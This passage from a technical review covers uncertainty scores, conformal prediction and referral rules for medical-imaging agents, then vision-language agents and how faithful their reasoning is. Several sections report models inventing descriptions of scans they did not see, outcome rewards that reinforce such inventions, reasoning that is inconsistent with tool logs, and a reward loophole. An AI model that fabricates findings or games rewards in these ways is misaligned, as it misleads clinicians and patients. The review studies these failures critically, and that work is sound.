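An ordinary landmark agent predicts a single Q-value for each action. In *Uncertainty Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Anatomical Landmark Detection in Medical Images* (2021), Browning, Kornreich and colleagues trained agents that instead predict a probability distribution for each action, an approach called distributional Q-learning. A patent for the method, *Uncertainty-aware deep reinforcement learning for anatomical landmark detection in medical images* (2024), describes a network that divides the range of total future reward, from −10 to 20, into 64 bins. For each of the six possible actions, the network outputs the probability that the reward will fall in each bin. The agent takes the action with the highest average reward.

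Training resembles ordinary deep Q-learning, except that the target is a distribution. Suppose the network predicts that the best action at the next position will bring a total reward of either 2 or 4, with equal probability. If the current step earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the target for the current action is either 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9 or 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8, again with equal probability.

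The uncertainty score comes from the distribution for the chosen move. If its peak has a probability of 0.2, the software finds the points on either side where the probability has fallen to 0.1 and measures the distance between them, called the full width at half maximum. The software averages this width over every step of the search. Each scan has two agents, one per landmark, and the larger of their averages is the score for the scan.

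Browning and colleagues used 1,552 MRI sequences of the knee, about three quarters of them for training and a fifth for testing. The agents looked for a small spike at the top of the fibula and a ridge on top of the shin bone, with average errors of 3.25 and 3.06 mm. The average error across both landmarks was 3.16 mm, compared with 4.36 mm for an agent that predicted single Q-values. Predicting distributions may not account for the whole improvement, because according to the patent, some of the distributional agents may also have used other refinements, such as double Q-learning.

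To test the score, reviewers who didn't know the widths sorted the results into successes and failures. A failure was an error of more than 10 mm or an image unlike the training data, such as a scan of a shoulder. The area under the curve was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold that caught 90% of the failures, the flag also marked 23% of the successes. Elsewhere, the patent gives an area of 0.96 for 291 test images, 41 of them failures, and doesn't explain the difference. At the 90% and 23% rates, the flag would catch about 37 of those 41 failures, miss about 4, and mark about 58 of the 250 successes.

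An MRI examination usually includes several sequences of the same knee, so the software can also try another sequence when the first score is too high. It flags the examination only if every sequence's score exceeds the threshold. The patent reports that this version caught 75% of failures and flagged only 0.7% of successes.

These results combine two tasks of very different difficulty. A person can easily recognise a shoulder scan in a set of knee scans, but is more likely to overlook a landmark that is 12 mm off in an otherwise normal knee. The combined figures don't show how often the score flags such errors. Errors of 5 to 9 mm counted as successes, although they are well above the average error.

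Training also doesn't force the distribution over future rewards to widen on a scan unlike any the agent has learned from. Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove. For example, if the edge of a bone is blurred, even a perfectly trained agent can't tell exactly where the bone ends. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) points out that a distribution over future rewards captures the aleatoric kind. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that a lack of relevant training data can also affect the distribution's spread, which is consistent with the knee results.

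The width can also mislead when the distribution has more than one peak. If there is a narrow peak at 1 and a slightly lower one at 8, the width at half maximum may be small because the software measures only the taller peak, even though the network has given substantial weight to two very different distances from the landmark. The patent suggests treating multiple peaks as a separate warning sign.

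### Hesitation and disagreement

Some agents output action probabilities, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how evenly the agent divides them among its actions:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all the actions. Two actions with a probability of 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69 nats (the unit when the formula uses natural logarithms), while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Six equally likely actions give 1.79, so a threshold chosen for one agent may not suit another with a different number of actions.

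Entropy takes little extra computation because the agent has already computed the probabilities, but it can be high when nothing is wrong. If a landmark lies 3 voxels to the left and 3 voxels up, "left" and "up" are equally good first moves. An agent that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 and will reach the landmark either way. Training can also change the entropy directly, as the randomness bonus for the contour agents does. Two interactive systems build related measures into the agent. MECCA includes a separate confidence network, and RL-PromptSeg has a reward based on entropy.

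Browning and colleagues' patent also reports an area under the curve of 0.76 for an entropy score. That score measures the spread of the predicted Q-values for the chosen move, so it provides little information about the entropy of action probabilities.

Running the search several times gives a more direct measure of uncertainty about the final position. López Diez, Juhl and colleagues (2022) used this to find malformed inner ears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Detection of Abnormal Anatomies*. They trained three agents for each landmark on 97 CT scans of normal ears. They reasoned that the agents should agree less about where the landmarks are if part of the ear is missing.

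The researchers tested this on 23 more normal scans and on copies of those scans with the cochlea, the spiral organ of hearing, replaced by random noise. They ran the agents five times on each scan, from random starting positions. They treated each set of five landmarks as a shape and measured how much the shapes differed, using the main ways in which normal ears vary. The area under the curve was 0.97, and the best threshold classified 96% of the 46 scans correctly. Measuring only the distances between the agents' answers did slightly worse, with an area of 0.95 in the best of the five runs.

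The agents may have reacted to the patch of noise rather than to the missing organ, the same problem Atrey and colleagues raised about covering part of an image. The 96% is also optimistic because it comes from the threshold that worked best on the test scans. The flag detects an unusual scan, not a misplaced landmark. None of the landmarks lies inside the cochlea, so an agent could still find the correct position in a scan that this method flags.

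An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and its uncertainty score is the spread of their answers. Repeated runs of one agent use the same network, so if it has learned to mistake one structure for another, they may all end at the wrong one. Separately trained networks are less likely to share such a mistake, unless it comes from a consistent error in the annotations, which they would all learn.

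### Regions with a stated coverage

A surgeon can't tell from a score of 9.6 or 0.69 how far the true landmark might be from the predicted position. Conformal prediction gives a region around that position and a stated coverage, which is the share of cases in which the region should contain the true landmark.

The simplest version needs a trained system and a calibration set, meaning annotated scans not used in training. Suppose there are 99 of them and the target coverage is 90%. The software measures the system's error on each scan and finds the tenth largest, say 4 mm. For a new patient, it draws a ball with a radius of 4 mm around the predicted landmark. If the new scan is the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The error therefore has a 10% chance of being among the ten largest, and the ball contains the landmark at least 90% of the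 time.

This argument requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration scans and the new scan carries no information. The argument doesn't depend on how the system found the landmark, so it applies to reinforcement-learning agents too. But a ball of the same size for every patient can't show which cases are doubtful. To vary the size, the software can divide each calibration error by an uncertainty score, such as the width, before ranking. If the tenth largest ratio is 0.5 mm per unit of width, a width of 6 gives a 3 mm ball and a width of 12 gives a 6 mm ball.

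*Reliable Uncertainty Quantification for 2D/3D Anatomical Landmark Localization Using Multi-Output Conformal Prediction* (Jonkers, Duchateau and colleagues, 2025) tested conformal methods on networks that predict landmarks in one pass, without an agent. These networks output a map of how likely each position is, so the regions can take irregular shapes. The table compares one of the paper's conformal methods with an ensemble and with dropout, which runs the same network repeatedly with random parts switched off. All three had a coverage target of 95%. The rank correlation measures how well region size predicted error size, with 1 being a perfect match.

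| Method | Coverage, head X-rays | Coverage, jaw CT | Rank correlation, head X-rays | Rank correlation, jaw CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 5.5% | 29.5% | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble | 25.2% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Conformal | 94.6% | 93.2% | 0.34 | 0.28 |

On CT scans, the landmark fell outside the ensemble's 95% region about six times in seven. Jonkers and colleagues explain that dropout and ensembles miss some sources of uncertainty, such as disagreement between annotators. But the ensemble's regions separated large errors from small ones better than the conformal regions did. An ensemble could therefore be better for deciding which scans to check, and the conformal method for deciding how far around the predicted point to look. The high correlation for dropout on CT mostly reflects larger errors that its own sampling introduced.

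A region can easily reach high coverage by being too large to be useful. Another conformal method in the study draws boxes, which covered 97.4% of the CT landmarks. The boxes averaged about 36 litres, several times the volume of a human head, because a few were enormous. The regions from the method in the table averaged 66 cubic millimetres, about the volume of a ball with a radius of 2.5 mm.

The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. If the region contains the landmark for all 900 typical patients but only 50 of 100 patients with unusual anatomy, coverage is still 95%. Jonkers and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each patient without making further assumptions or producing regions too large to be useful.

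### From a score to a referral rule

Someone has to choose the uncertainty threshold above which the software refers a case to a clinician. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 scans and gets 5% of them wrong. If the threshold flags 80% of the wrong results and 10% of the correct ones, the clinician reviews 40 of the 50 wrong results and 95 of the 950 correct ones, or 135 cases in total. The other 10 errors are not flagged.

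If the clinician corrects every error in the flagged group, the error rate falls from 5% to 1%. A random selection of 135 scans would contain only about 7 errors, so reviewing the flagged scans finds far more errors for the same number of scans. Even so, 70% of the flagged results are correct. The second row of the table uses the rates Browning and colleagues reported for their knee agents.

| Flag | Errors flagged | Correct results flagged | Cases to review | Errors not flagged |
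|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors, marks 10% of correct results | 40 | 95 | 135 | 10 |
| Catches 90% of errors, marks 23% of correct results | 45 | 219 | 264 | 5 |

The clinician would review about 129 more scans to find five more errors. This may be worthwhile if surgeons use the landmark to plan an operation, but not if the next step only crops the image around it.

Verboom and colleagues tested a referral rule on a much larger scale in 2025, with a one-pass system for breast screening. As Healthcare in Europe describes it, the system estimates the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. It clears or recalls a woman on its own only when it is confident, and two radiologists read every other examination. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that the test used 41,469 past mammograms from 15,522 women. With entropy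 as the measure of uncertainty, the strategy detected 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, similar to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations, according to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*.

Researchers often judge uncertainty scores by their calibration. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the results it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct. Good calibration helps a clinician interpret a probability, but recalibrating the scores can't improve a referral list if the cases stay in the same order. If a clinician has time to check the 135 most uncertain scans, they will check the same 135 even if every score is halved.

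Maganti and Gowda (2026), in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested uncertainty estimates on one-pass networks that outline blood vessels in the retina, skin lesions and polyps. Better calibration was not associated with better error detection. In four of nine combinations of dataset and network, the method that ranked errors best overall did not catch the most errors when a reviewer could check only 20% of the image.

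The best method also depended on which unit of the image the software referred for review. On one set of retinal images, changing that unit, for instance from single pixels to larger regions, reversed the ranking of methods in 62.9% of the settings tested. On polyp images, a dropout score caught 46% of the errors when the software referred fixed blocks and 80% when it referred the highest-scoring patches. An agent's designers would also have to choose whether to refer a whole mask, one slice or a stretch of the outline. Maganti and Gowda assumed that reviewers correct everything they receive, and no clinicians took part.

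### Errors that pass without a flag

All these scores come from the system they are supposed to check. If a policy gives an action a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.06 whether the action is right or wrong. The spine agent of Liao and colleagues always settled on one position, correct or not, so rerunning it would not have exposed an alignment that was off by one vertebra.

Uncertainty scores also tend to predict errors poorly where experts disagree. In Maganti and Gowda's retinal images, two annotators disagreed on 5.3% of the pixels, almost all of them within two pixels of a vessel's edge. On these disputed pixels, every score was close to chance at predicting whether the network was wrong. The flag may therefore give a clinician little help where a tumour's outline is hardest to draw.

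Unfamiliar images cause larger failures. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), which tests a one-pass network for brain tumours, shows that an uncertainty flag can still help with them. Severe noise lowered the network's average Dice score from 0.990 to 0.089. At moderate noise, entropy separated failed slices from successful ones with an area under the curve of 0.843. This is useful but leaves many errors unflagged, and it was measured under milder noise than the level that ruined the masks.

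Suppose the hospital in the referral example buys a new scanner. The agent's error rate rises to 20%, and the flag now catches only half of the errors while still marking 10% of correct results. The clinician's workload rises only from 135 to 180 cases, but unflagged errors rise from 10 to 100.

Conformal prediction is also vulnerable to this. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) notes that differences in magnetic field strength, scanner software and patients between hospitals violate the method's exchangeability assumption. On microscope slides, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage met its target on familiar data but not on data from a different source. Coverage also missed its target when only the proportions of the diagnoses changed.

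Coverage can fall far below its target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease from patient records, with a target coverage of 90%. On patients from a second database, coverage was only 22% to 25%. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. The paper suggests treating a fall in coverage as a warning that a model no longer suits its patients. But a hospital can measure coverage only if it knows the correct answer for a sample of its own cases. It can also use that sample to recalibrate the regions, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* recommends.

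Another approach is to measure the lack of training data directly. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that two such measures, added to deep Q-learning, could reliably flag abnormal states. The experiments used simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and the abnormal states were pure noise. A scan from an unfamiliar scanner differs from the training data much more subtly.

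### Doubt about a step and doubt about the result

Adding up an agent's uncertainty at each step doesn't give its uncertainty about the final result. An agent may be uncertain at ten steps but correct itself and finish in the right place, or it may take a wrong turn early on and follow clear anatomy to the wrong structure with low entropy at every step.

Averaging can also hide a failure at the end of the search. Suppose a landmark agent takes 40 steps with a width of 6 as it approaches the right region, then 10 steps with a width of 20 as it searches for the exact spot. The average is 8.8, below the threshold of 9.6 in Browning and colleagues' patent, so the software would not flag the scan. The patent allows the width to be measured over only part of the search. The last steps would be a natural choice here, but measuring only those would miss an agent whose width was large early on and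 small by the time it stopped in the wrong place.

Even an accurate uncertainty estimate for a landmark may not show a clinician how certain the diagnosis is. In *From landmark uncertainty to clinical confidence*, Clement, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) studied hip screening in newborns, in which clinicians mark points on an ultrasound image and calculate an angle from them. An angle of at least 60° counts as healthy. Their network outputs a map of likely positions for each point in a single pass. The software repeatedly draws positions from these maps and calculates the angle each time. Its confidence that the hip is healthy is the share of these angles that are 60° or above. They report that this confidence correlated strongly with that of clinicians who assessed the same scans.

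Suppose one baby's hip angle is measured at 75° with a standard deviation of 3°, and another's at 61° with a standard deviation of 1°. If the errors follow a bell curve, the first hip is almost certainly above the healthy limit of 60°, while the second has a 16% chance of being below it. Flagging scans by landmark uncertainty would select the first baby's scan, but a clinician should check the second.

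## Language-model agents that explain their steps in words

A clinician can use an uncertainty score to decide which result to check, but not to find out what might be wrong with it. Some newer agents can write a reason for each step because they run on a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. The text can include a command to run another program, called a tool, which might enlarge a region of a scan or outline an organ. Developers use reinforcement learning to train the model to choose useful commands.

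### A segmentation agent turn by turn

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues presented MedSAM-Agent, in which a language model operates a segmentation program. The program draws a mask from a box or a few clicks, which a clinician would normally supply. In the first turn, the model receives the image and a description of the target, such as the left kidney. It then issues one command, for example to place a box at certain coordinates. The program draws a mask and lays it over the image in semi-transparent green.

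In the second turn, the model receives this picture and can add another box, add a point or stop. A positive point marks tissue the mask should include, and a negative point marks tissue it should leave out. After each box or point, the program updates the green mask and the next turn begins. The experiments limited each run to five turns.

The model first learned to imitate 449,133 example runs. A simulated user with access to the expert's mask produced these runs, although Liu and colleagues call them expert-curated. The simulated user began with a slightly displaced box or a click near the centre of the target, then clicked inside the largest error. The software kept a click only if it raised the intersection over union (IoU) by more than 0.04. The model then trained with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 cases that had needed three to five rounds.

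The reward combines the outcome with the process:

R = 0.2F + 0.8 · clip(Q + 0.1I − O − 0.01C)

- F is the format score, half for placing a box or point and half for issuing the stop command.
- Q is the quality of the final mask, the average of its IoU and its Dice score.
- I is the sum of all increases in IoU from one turn to the next.
- O is the drop from the best IoU in the run to the final one.
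- C is the length of the run.

The clip function keeps the expression in brackets between 0 and 1. Suppose the IoU is 0.60 after a box, 0.75 after one point and 0.70 after a second point, and the model then stops. If C counts the boxes and points, the reward is about 0.76. Stopping after the first point would have given 0.84. About two fifths of the difference comes from the poorer final mask, and the rest comes from the process terms O and C.

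Liu and colleagues used 21 public datasets of CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound, retinal and endoscopic images. The table shows how much each stage of training contributed.

| Training | Mean Dice score | Mean number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | 4.34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.678 | 2.23 |
| Imitation only | 0.769 | 2.35 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.794 | 2.11 |

Most of the accuracy came from imitation. The best competing model, which segments from a text description in one pass, averaged 0.776 and scored slightly higher than the agent on CT and MRI. The agent's segmentation program scored 0.876 when the researchers gave it a single box fitted to the expert's mask, so the agent's own boxes and points could be improved considerably. With a weaker segmentation program, the agent scored higher than the fitted box on X-rays (0.798 to 0.706) and ultrasound (0.658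 to 0.569).

Liu and colleagues did not have MedSAM-Agent write a reason before each command during reinforcement learning, because they wanted it to run faster and to rely on image details instead of "textual deliberation". A reviewer therefore sees the boxes, points and masks but no explanation, as with the agents in earlier sections.

### Agents that write before they act

*MEDVISTAGYM* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment for agents that write out their reasoning. The agents answer questions about medical images and can use fifteen tools, including programs that zoom in, find and outline structures, or search PubMed. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning and then calls a tool, whose output becomes part of the input for the next step. The agent can make up to six calls before it answers.

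The agent earns one reward for following the required format, another for a correct answer, and a third if the answer is correct and it used at least one tool. None of these rewards depends on whether the reasoning is true.

Giving the untrained model tools lowered its average accuracy over six sets of questions from 54.66% to 38.88%. The trained agent, MedVista-R1, reached 63.09%. About three quarters of its gain over the model without tools came from one dataset, SLAKE, where accuracy rose from 43% to 81%. On another dataset, VQA-RAD, accuracy fell by about two points. Lu and colleagues describe cases in which the agent used its tools correctly and reasoned coherently but still gave a wrong answer.

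### The tool log and the written reasoning

An agent like MedVista-R1 leaves two records of each run, a tool log and written reasoning. The tool log contains every command, its settings and its output. If the log records a crop at certain coordinates, a reviewer can repeat the crop and get the same picture. The written reasoning is the text the model produced between commands. It may state that the agent zoomed in because of a shadow at the base of the left lung, but the reviewer cannot confirm this by rerunning the tool, because the model might have chosen the same crop without any shadow there.

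Even an exact log of an agent's steps doesn't show that any of them affected its answer. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined two agents that crop ordinary photographs to find small objects. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the crops behind each correct answer, and judged that at least one contained the object in question for 57% of one agent's correct answers and 43% of the other agent's. In the remaining cases, the agent had cropped the wrong places, so it may have found the object in the full photograph or guessed from the answer options.

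The reasoning can also be inconsistent with the log. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) cites evidence of such mismatches in tool-using agents trained with rewards for the final outcome.

### How a correct answer rewards a false description

Both medical agents learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In both projects, the model makes a group of eight attempts at each training case. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the attempt's advantage. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

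Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question about a chest X-ray, and only the answer earns a reward.

| Attempt | Description of the X-ray | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accurate | Correct | 1 | +1 |
| B | Invented | Correct | 1 | +1 |
| C | Accurate | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | Invented | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces the invented description in attempt B as much as the accurate one in attempt A, and it discourages the accurate description in attempt C. Over thousands of questions, training favors accurate descriptions only if they lead to correct answers more often than invented ones do. It does not favor them when the agent can infer the answer from the wording of the question alone.

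The tool bonus in MedVistaGym doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can earn it by making a useless crop of the image and guessing the answer correctly. *FaithEyes* (2026) criticises rewards of this form for ignoring whether any image returned by a tool contributed to the answer.

### Changing the image

If a model's reasoning describes what is in a scan, a different scan should often lead to a different answer. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on three versions of one vision-language model. The first had no medical training, the second was trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions without images, and the third by reinforcement learning on questions with images. Each version answered 400 questions three times, once with the correct image, once with a blank grey image and once with an image from another question.

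| Version | Accuracy with the correct image | Answers that changed with the other image | Responses that described the image but kept the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 48.2% | 38% |
| Rewards, text only | 56.2% | 50.0% | 40% |
| Rewards, with images | 58.8% | 39.8% | 43% |

The version that learned from images became slightly more accurate, but its answers depended less on the image. When it made a claim about something visible in the scan, its answer stayed the same with the other image about 61% of the time.

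For a question about whether the liver was normal, the researchers replaced the abdominal CT with a chest X-ray. The version trained with images wrote that a chest X-ray was unsuitable for judging the liver and did not call the liver normal. The version trained only on text also wrote that the X-ray gave no detailed view of the liver, but it then described the liver's size and shape and concluded that it looked normal.

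An unchanged answer is limited evidence because the same answer may be correct for both patients, for example if both have a normal liver. If half of all correct answers are "yes", even a perfect reader would keep the same answer about half the time. The fall from 48.2% to 39.8% is more informative because every version answered the same questions.

There is also some doubt about what the altered images were. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, a later paper from the same group (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), gives matching accuracy figures for these three versions but describes the altered image as the original with its patches scrambled. That would be a different test, because a scrambled scan has no correct answer of its own.

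The later paper also removed the image. The version trained with images still answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, four points fewer than with the image, while the version without medical training answered 34.5% correctly. This training therefore improved accuracy by 20 points without an image and by about 2 points with one. Part of the larger gain could come from the trained version answering more often when the image is missing.

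Large commercial models have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked 2025 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Across six sets of questions, four such models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without any images.

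Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored the commercial models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations, even though they described X-rays the model could not see. A clinician therefore can't tell from the text alone whether a model used the scan. The result doesn't show that models ignore images when they have them.

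### Changing the reasoning

Swapping the image tests whether the image affects the answer, but not whether the written reasoning does. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the reasoning in two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. Each model answered questions about radiology images and wrote a short justification. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in the justification, such as "enlarged" to "normal", so that the text implied a different answer. The researchers inserted the altered text as though the original model had just written it, then let that model finish with an answer.

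LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the altered justification in 73.5% of cases, and MedGemma in 61.6%. Rewording the justification while keeping its meaning changed only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's. This is good evidence that the justification often influences the answer.

The influence depended heavily on which detail changed. The table gives the share of cases in which the answer followed the edit.

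| Edited detail | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Size | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Left or right side | 17.2% | 47.4% |

The rates for left and right are low, although they are based on only 29 and 38 questions. They mean that a model may write "left" and then give an answer that doesn't depend on that word. This matters because a surgeon who trusts the wrong side could operate on it.

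The researchers also presented the altered text as a note from someone else. MedGemma adopted the note's conclusion in 46.1% of cases when it was labelled as a senior radiologist's and in 42.5% when it was labelled as a medical student's. LLaVA-Med's rates for these two labels did not differ significantly. LLaVA-Med followed the text 16.0% of the time when the label read "Your own earlier finding", compared with 73.5% when the same text replaced its own reasoning. Asking a model to reconsider its earlier statement is therefore a poor test of whether that statement affected its answer.

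Bhowal and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Moll and colleagues planted hints in questions about chest X-rays and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned them. The hints included a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a box drawn on the image. Hints in text altered the explanations more than hints in the image, and a model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its explanations.

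The two kinds of test are compatible, because a model can invent a finding without using the scan and then base its answer on that invention. The text then causes the answer but is useless as evidence about the patient. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the scan with a grey rectangle, both models followed the altered text more often, by 2.4 points for LLaVA-Med and 12.4 points for MedGemma.

LLaVA-Med wrote only about 11 words per answer and MedGemma about 30, and neither used tools, so the results may not carry over to an agent that writes a paragraph before each of six tool calls. A similar test would be easy to run on MedSAM-Agent, which writes nothing. An auditor could add an obvious error to the green mask and check whether the agent places its next point there.

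### Rewarding the steps

A process reward depends on what the agent does during a run. Designers have attached such rewards to different parts of the run, and each choice leaves something unchecked.

Hou and colleagues reward the output of each tool. A judge model receives the question and the cropped image and decides whether the crop contains useful evidence. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, because early experiments showed that judging the agent's text and code was unreliable and expensive. The trained agent's crops contained the right object much more often, with no loss of accuracy. This makes the log more informative, but an agent could still crop the right place and ignore what is there.

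Other designers reward the text itself. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks a reference answer into single statements and uses them to score the model's response for visual accuracy, consistent reasoning and compliance with the instructions. On general images, this worked better than rewarding only the answer. This scoring would penalize the invented description in attempt B above. But a statement can match the reference and still play no part in the model's decision, so text that scores higher is more accurate but not necessarily more faithful.

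*RECAP* (2026) still bases the reward on the final answer but distributes it over the reasoning according to when the model's attention returns to the image. Attention returned to the image repeatedly in correct attempts but faded after the beginning of incorrect ones.

The second paper by Zafar and colleagues describes a model trained with a reward for depending on the image. The model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 if its answer changes when a similar image with a different correct answer replaces the original. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points. But when the researchers altered the images as in their earlier test, the trained model kept its answer 69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% before training, which they report as an unfavourable result. The reward also has a loophole, since a model earns the 0.5 for switching from one wrong answer to another. The trained model answers directly,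 so there is no reasoning to check.

A medical agent from October 2026 has a reward that asks for evidence. In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model to diagnose rare diseases in simulated consultations, which typically take 20 to 30 decisions. The agent can question the patient, choose among 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, and ask eight specialist departments to interpret the results. If the case includes images, the reward for a diagnosis is:

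R = d · (0.10 + 0.90√c)

Here d is the credit for a correct diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and c is the share of available imaging records for which the agent has obtained a specialist's report. With four records available, a fully correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with one, 0.74 with two and 1.00 with all four. A wrong diagnosis earns nothing, however many reports the agent collects.

After reinforcement learning, the agent diagnosed 37.1% of 2,500 cases correctly, up from 24.7% after imitation alone. It scored 32.5% when a diagnosis counted only if the agent had also obtained at least half of the available test findings. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate overall, at 37.9%, but fell to 25.7% under the stricter rule. The ablation experiments removed parts of the training procedure but kept the evidence term, so they don't show how much of the improvement that term caused.

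The reward depends on a report arriving and doesn't measure whether the agent used it. To examine this, two senior physicians reviewed 200 runs that had ended in an accepted diagnosis and rated 83% of the runs 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Because the sample contained no failed diagnoses, it can't show whether the reasoning would have alerted a physician to a mistake.

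The agent became worse at one safety check. The researchers sometimes gave it an image of the wrong body part or from the wrong type of scanner. After imitation, it caught 73.3% of the wrong body parts and 92.2% of the wrong scan types. After reinforcement learning, it obtained more reports, but these rates fell to 52.6% and 82.2%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the training signal for detecting these errors was too coarse.

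### What readable text offers a clinician

A radiologist can do little with Q-values of 2.71 for one action and 2.10 for another, but can check the sentence "there is a mass in the right lower lobe" against the image. If there is no mass, the radiologist has a reason to distrust the result, whether or not the sentence describes what caused it. Attribution maps also point to a place, but they don't show what the model supposedly found there.

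Text also lets a clinician challenge a specific claim. In the experiment by Bhowal and colleagues, switching a finding in the reasoning between present and absent usually changed the answer, so correcting a false finding and running the model again could correct the result. Correcting a mistake about left and right would be less dependable. A follow-up question is easier to ask, but the reply is also generated text, and what caused it is just as uncertain.

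A log of the agent's tool calls makes its written explanation more useful. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that real clinical settings require, among other things, that every action be auditable. A complete log can meet that requirement even if the written reasoning is unfaithful. Software could display each sentence beside the crop or mask the agent produced at that step. If the text refers to the left kidney but the crop shows the right one, a clinician can reject the result without knowing which record better reflects the model's decision.

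## Designs in which a clinician prompts and corrects the agent

Some designs let a clinician who rejects an agent's result work with the agent to correct it, usually by clicking on the image. These designs differ in who starts the work, who corrects it and who decides that it is finished.

MedSAM-Agent, by Liu and colleagues, requires the least clinician input because the model places and corrects its own boxes and clicks. RL-PromptSeg, the prostate system in *Promptable segmentation with region exploration enables minimal-effort expert-level prostate cancer delineation*, takes one click from a clinician and then runs without further input. *Iteratively-Refined Interactive 3D Medical Image Segmentation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents IteR-MRL, which relies on a clinician's corrections in every round.

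| System | Who starts | Who corrects | Who decides to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM-Agent | The agent, from a description of the target | The agent | The agent |
| RL-PromptSeg | The clinician, with one click | The agent | The software, when the mask stops changing or after a fixed number of steps |
| IteR-MRL | A separate segmentation network | The clinician marks errors and the agent adjusts the mask | The clinician |

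These are the intended roles, but most of the experiments used a simulated user in place of a clinician. This is a program that usually clicks where the mask is most wrong.

### Clicks in every round

IteR-MRL starts from a rough mask, which can come from any segmentation network. The software stores the mask as a probability for each voxel, for example the probability that the voxel belongs to a tumour. Every voxel has its own agent, and all the agents share one policy. A round of corrections has five steps:

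1. The clinician clicks on places where the mask is wrong and marks each as tumour or background.
2. The software turns the clicks into two hint maps, one for tumour and one for background. Each map gives every voxel's distance to the nearest click of that type. Changes in brightness along the way add to the distance, so a click has its strongest effect within an evenly bright region.
3. Each agent receives its voxel's brightness, current probability and two hint values. The network also combines this with information from neighbouring voxels.
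4. Each agent raises or lowers its voxel's probability by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, within the limits of 0 and 1.
5. The software shows the clinician the new mask.

The agent's reward is the decrease in cross-entropy, and a voxel's cross-entropy is −ln of the probability assigned to its correct label. If the agent raises the tumour probability of a tumour voxel from 0.3 to 0.7, the cross-entropy falls from 1.20 to 0.36 and the reward is about 0.85. The same change on a healthy voxel gives a reward of about −0.85.

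The permitted actions limit how quickly a correction takes effect. Suppose the mask includes every voxel with a probability above 0.5. A voxel at 0.05 can reach only 0.45 in one round, so it stays outside the mask even if the clinician clicked directly on it. An action of ±1.0 would remove this delay, but when Liao and colleagues added one, the final average Dice score fell from 0.885 to 0.880. No action leaves a probability unchanged, so unless a voxel is already at 0 or 1, its probability changes in every round, however far it is from a click.

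Liao and colleagues tested the system on brain tumours in 40 MRI scans. In each of five rounds, a simulated user clicked near the centres of the five largest errors. To find out how much the clicks contributed, the researchers repeated the test with random noise in place of the hint maps, and again with clicks at random voxels. The table gives the average Dice score.

| Clicks so far | Clicks on the largest errors | Noise instead of hints | Clicks at random voxels |
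|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.844 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| 10 | 0.868 | 0.795 | 0.755 |
| 15 | 0.876 | 0.802 | 0.748 |
| 20 | 0.882 | 0.806 | 0.743 |
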